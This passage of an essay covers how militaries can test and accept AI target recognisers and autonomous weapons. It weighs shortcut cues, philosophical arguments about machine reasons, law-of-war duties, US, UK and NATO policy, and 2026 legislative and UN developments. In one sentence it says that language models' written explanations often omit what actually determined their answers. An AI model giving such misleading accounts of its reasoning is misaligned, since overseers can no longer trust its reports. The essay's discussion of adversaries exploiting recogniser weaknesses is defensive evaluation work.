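This gives 70%. Testers then swap the backgrounds of some desert images. A recogniser has a 90% chance of passing this test if it relies on the vehicle and a 10% chance if it relies on the background.

| Evidence | Probability that it relies on the vehicle | Expected accuracy in the forest |
|---|---|---|
| 95% on 1,000 desert images | 50% | 70% |
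| 95% on 10,000 desert images | 50% | 70% |
| 95% in the desert, and it passes the swap test | 90% | 86% |
| 95% in the desert, and it fails the swap test | 10% | 54% |

Testing on another 9,000 desert images would not change the forecast, because both kinds of recogniser do equally well on them. The swap test raises or lowers the forecast by 16 points, depending on the result, and needs no forest images. If the army requires 80%, that result determines whether the recogniser is acceptable. Knowing which cue the recogniser uses is therefore evidence about its reliability, so even people who care only about reliability have a reason to find out what it is.

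They do not need an explanation of every parameter, since the testers in the example learned about the cue by changing images. If the army could get several hundred labelled pictures from the forest, it could measure accuracy there directly, whatever the recogniser relied on. Knowing the cue matters most where nobody can test, such as in enemy-held territory.

Knowing which cues a system relies on also matters more in war than in medicine, because an enemy adapts on purpose. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics, so doctors have to keep checking old drugs, but bacteria don't study a drug's weaknesses. An enemy can study a recogniser's weaknesses, so even a legitimate cue can fail. For example, a recogniser that relies on the shape of the turret will probably mistake an inflatable tank with a realistic turret for a real tank. Testers who know about the cue can at least check for this error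 by using an inflatable tank.

### Whether a machine can act for the right reasons

So far, a network's reasons have meant the features its output depended on. In an argument published in 2015, the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser instead use "reason" to mean a consideration that an agent takes to count in favour of an act, such as the fact that an enemy is about to kill someone. In this sense, even a weapon that recognises tanks by their turrets does not attack for the right reasons.

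They make two arguments. One is that nobody can reduce moral judgement to a list of rules, and that applying it takes abilities a machine cannot have, such as perceiving a fact as morally important. The other grants, for the sake of argument, that a machine could make all the same choices as a good soldier, and runs roughly as follows:

1. When someone decides to kill in war, it matters morally whether they do it for the right reasons, even if the killing is otherwise permissible.
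2. Acting for a reason requires an attitude towards it, such as believing that it counts in favour of the act.
3. Machines have no such attitudes.
4. A killing that a machine decides on is therefore morally deficient in one respect, even if a good soldier would have made the same decision.

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser support the first step with two imaginary soldiers. One is a racist who joins a just war for the chance to kill people he hates, but never breaks the rules. The other is a sociopath who also fights lawfully but is not moved at all by moral considerations. Most people would be uneasy about an army that deliberately recruited such soldiers, and Purves, Jenkins and Strawser think deploying autonomous weapons is similar.

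They think there is always a strong reason against letting a machine make life-or-death decisions, but that other reasons can outweigh it, for instance if the machine makes far fewer mistakes than soldiers do, so they do not call for a ban.

Critics can reject the first step, because whether an attack is permissible does not seem to depend on the attacker's motives. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser reply that people still care about a police officer's intentions even when the officer is only carrying out official duties. But the examples may be less helpful than they seem, because a real commander would worry that the racist soldier will commit a crime one day, and it is hard to put that worry aside even when the example rules the crime out. If the unease comes from expecting future crimes, it is a concern about reliability.

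Another reply is that the weapon is only an instrument. A landmine has no reasons for killing anyone, and people judge those who laid it. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser accept the awkward consequence that a mine able to tell soldiers from children would face a moral objection that an ordinary mine does not, because only the smarter mine chooses whom to kill. They add that the smarter mine would still be better at distinguishing legitimate targets. If the weapon is only an instrument, the reasons that matter are those of the commander who sends it, and they can only be as good as the commander's knowledge of what it will attack.

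The third step depends on what it takes to have a reason. The weapons discussed in 2015 were narrow systems that could not hold a conversation. A language model can now write a paragraph explaining why it should spare a hospital. Someone who defines reasons by their function may say that the model responds to the right reason if the hospital's presence actually lowers the target's score. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser would still ask whether there is any attitude behind the calculation. The written explanation doesn't settle this, particularly because models' explanations often omit what determined their answers.

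The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that a useful military robot, like a human soldier, must tell combatants from non-combatants. Because robots will sometimes get this wrong, the article argues, they should also be able to interpret and respond to human blame. Responding to blame might make a robot more accurate, but it does not answer an objection about motives. *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI* (Jenkins and Purves, 2016) extends the question from weapons to other decisions people delegate to machines, including who receives benefits and who bears burdens.

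No test can resolve this dispute, and the objection applies equally to every autonomous weapon, so it cannot help an official choose between two recognisers. The objection is weaker against decision-support systems because a person makes the decision. But an officer who attacks a target only because the software ranked it first has not judged the target either.

### What the law of war requires

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Britain is a party. The United States signed but never ratified the treaty, though it accepts distinction and proportionality as binding and reviews the legality of new weapons under its own policy.

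| Rule | Obligation | What people need to know about an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction (Articles 48 and 52) | Direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives | Whether its labels are correct in this place |
| Proportionality (Article 51) | Do not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated | Which civilians its estimate of harm leaves out |
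| Precautions (Article 57) | Do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian or specially protected | Which data it used, and whether another source agrees |
| Weapons review (Article 36) | Determine whether using a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances | Where and how it fails |

None of these articles mentions an explanation of how a weapon or a computer works. On a narrow reading, commanders may therefore rely on an opaque system with a good record, just as they may rely on a radar set or an informant. The Yugoslavia tribunal took a similar approach to commanders' knowledge in 2003, in the case of Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general. It asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected. That test doesn't require the attacker to understand every instrument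 that supplied the information.

In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended that states prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. This standard concerns a weapon's effects, so a tester could meet it without explaining the neural network's parameters, by showing what the weapon attacks and ignores in the places where a force will use it.

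The duty to verify is the hardest to apply to an opaque system. It requires an officer to do everything feasible, which generally means everything practically possible in the circumstances at the time. An officer who could open the satellite image behind a recommendation, and had time to look, will struggle to claim they did everything feasible if they didn't look. If the system cannot show its sources, checking them is not feasible, so the rule, read alone, would require less of an army that bought a more opaque system. Article 57 partly corrects this, because it also requires feasible precautions in the choice of means and methods of attack. An investigator can therefore ask why the army chose a system that left its officers so little to check.

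Confidence figures also matter legally. The Protocol requires an attacker to presume that a person is a civilian when there is doubt, but it does not define how much doubt is enough. If a program reports 90% confidence but is right 25% of the time, an officer who sees that figure will not notice the doubt that should have stopped the attack.

A wrong cue can also make a weapon lawful in one place and unlawful in another. The Protocol prohibits attacks with weapons that the attacker cannot direct at a specific military objective. A recogniser that responds to sand may find tanks well enough on the range where its pictures were taken, but could direct fire at buses in a town built on sand. A weapons reviewer who saw only the average accuracy would miss this, even though Article 36 requires the review to determine whether the weapon's use would be prohibited in "some or all circumstances".

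The law therefore does not require anyone to explain how the model works in general. But in practice, reviewers and commanders can hardly meet these duties without knowing when the system fails. Where tests are missing, they can work this out only if they know the main cue the system relies on.

### National and international policy

On paper, US policy goes further than the treaty. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires technologies and data sources to be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". But designers only have to provide what is "appropriate", in proportion to the possible consequences of an unintended attack, and "relevant personnel" need not include the operator. The operator's interface must show clearly what the system will do and what the operator has to do, but the directive doesn't require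 it to show why the system chose a target.

Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three before use. They check, among other things, that the armed service will monitor changes in the environment and the input data, and that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it misbehaves. A weapon needs a new approval if its algorithms, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. This is sensible for a network that relies on a shortcut, since any of those changes could make the shortcut fail.

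Several kinds of system are exempt from this senior review, including semi-autonomous weapons and supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming objects. In urgent cases, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review, although the waiver does not mention the clause on explainable technology. The directive also excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, so it probably doesn't cover software that only ranks targets for an officer, even though the ranking may lead to an attack.

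A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, but no revised text appears to have become public by early December. In a letter to the defence secretary, the Office of Senator Gallego (2026) asked how the department would balance rapid adoption with protection against enemy manipulation. It warned that an enemy might deliberately trigger a friendly-fire incident so that the host country restricts American bases. Such an enemy would have a strong motive to look for a shortcut that a recogniser relies on. The update's wording also matters because the definition of an autonomous weapon determines which systems need senior approval. Just Security argues for updating the present definitions instead of replacing them.

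The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft of the 2027 defence bill that a Senate committee finished in June. The draft would write the existing review into law, require systems to keep "records of target selection data and logic", and set up a collection of reports on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It would also make the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for checking that weapons work against adaptive enemies. The Pentagon had asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds that year.

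The contents of a record of a neural network's "logic" are hard to specify, since saved parameters, inputs and scores do not give a readable reason. The incident reports would help testers find wrong cues the system relied on, except when it attacked the right target anyway.

A committee draft is not binding. In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress urged Congress to include robust safeguards in the final bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text that negotiators had agreed on 8 December. That text, still a bill at that point, is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). It has sections on regional test centres, an alternative route for testing certain programmes, and autonomy in unmanned ships. The June rules may have changed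 during the negotiations.

British and NATO policies use similarly flexible language. The UK Ministry of Defence's 2022 ethical principles require that relevant individuals appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs, and that designers build in ways to make this possible. NATO's 2021 strategy includes "explainability and traceability" among its principles and says that people should be able to appropriately understand AI applications. Words such as "appropriately" and "relevant" let one policy cover both a spelling checker and a missile, but they leave the official who accepts a system to decide how much understanding is enough.

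The United Nations has not produced binding rules on autonomous weapons. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, who met in Geneva from 16 November 2026, could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a legally binding ban. Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling its content or legal status. *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (Jurist, 2026) also attributes the outcome to opposition from Russia and the United States. Because the convention works by consensus, either country can hold up any further agreement.

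### What to ask for at three levels of risk

An official deciding whether to accept a system therefore has principles to follow but few thresholds. The table synthesizes the evidence and arguments so far, and no government has adopted it as a standard.

| | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Example** | Software that flags engines for inspection | Software that recognises or ranks targets for an officer with time to check | An autonomous weapon, or advice that people must follow within seconds |
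| **Tests** | A held-out test, then a random sample of outputs every month | Tests in every permitted setting, with the worst result reported separately | The same tests by a team independent of the supplier, plus an opposing team free to use decoys and camouflage |
| **Knowledge of the cue** | A list of suspected shortcuts | The main cue, confirmed by changing the inputs | The main cue, confirmed by two different methods |
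| **Access to the system** | The ability to submit inputs | Scores, and a full description of the training data | Parameters, training data and every version in use |
| **What the operator receives** | A way to report mistakes | Sources, their dates, and the conditions tested | Limits on place, time and type of target, which the operator can check before launch |
| **If nobody can identify the cue** | Accept, and keep sampling | Accept only in the conditions tested, with a second source for every target | Reject, unless independent safeguards prevent an attack on the wrong target |

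The standard "confirmed by changing the inputs" needs a numerical pass mark, such as no changed answers in 300 independent background swaps. Testers should set the pass mark before testing and repeat the test for each cue on their list.

The risk level depends on how people use the software, so it can change while the code stays the same. A translation program is low risk when a linguist checks its drafts. In Airwars' fictional case, where nobody on duty could read the original message, the same kind of program belonged at least in the middle column.

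Some fast defensive weapons may qualify for the exception in the last row. A ship's gun may have only seconds to stop a missile, but ordinary software can check from radar measurements that the object is approaching at several hundred metres a second. If the gun cannot fire unless the object passes that check, a recognition network that relies on a wrong cue is much less likely to cause an attack on a fishing boat. The check wouldn't protect a friendly jet flying towards the ship at the same speed, so the testers would have to try that case separately.

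Rejecting a system can also do harm if the present method is worse. Tired analysts miss vehicles and misidentify civilians too, so the official needs their error rate under the same conditions. If a new system looks better but testers are still unsure which cue it relies on, the official can accept it for one area and a fixed period, such as 90 days, while testers collect images in which the suspected associations don't hold. Any use after that period or outside that area should require a new signature.
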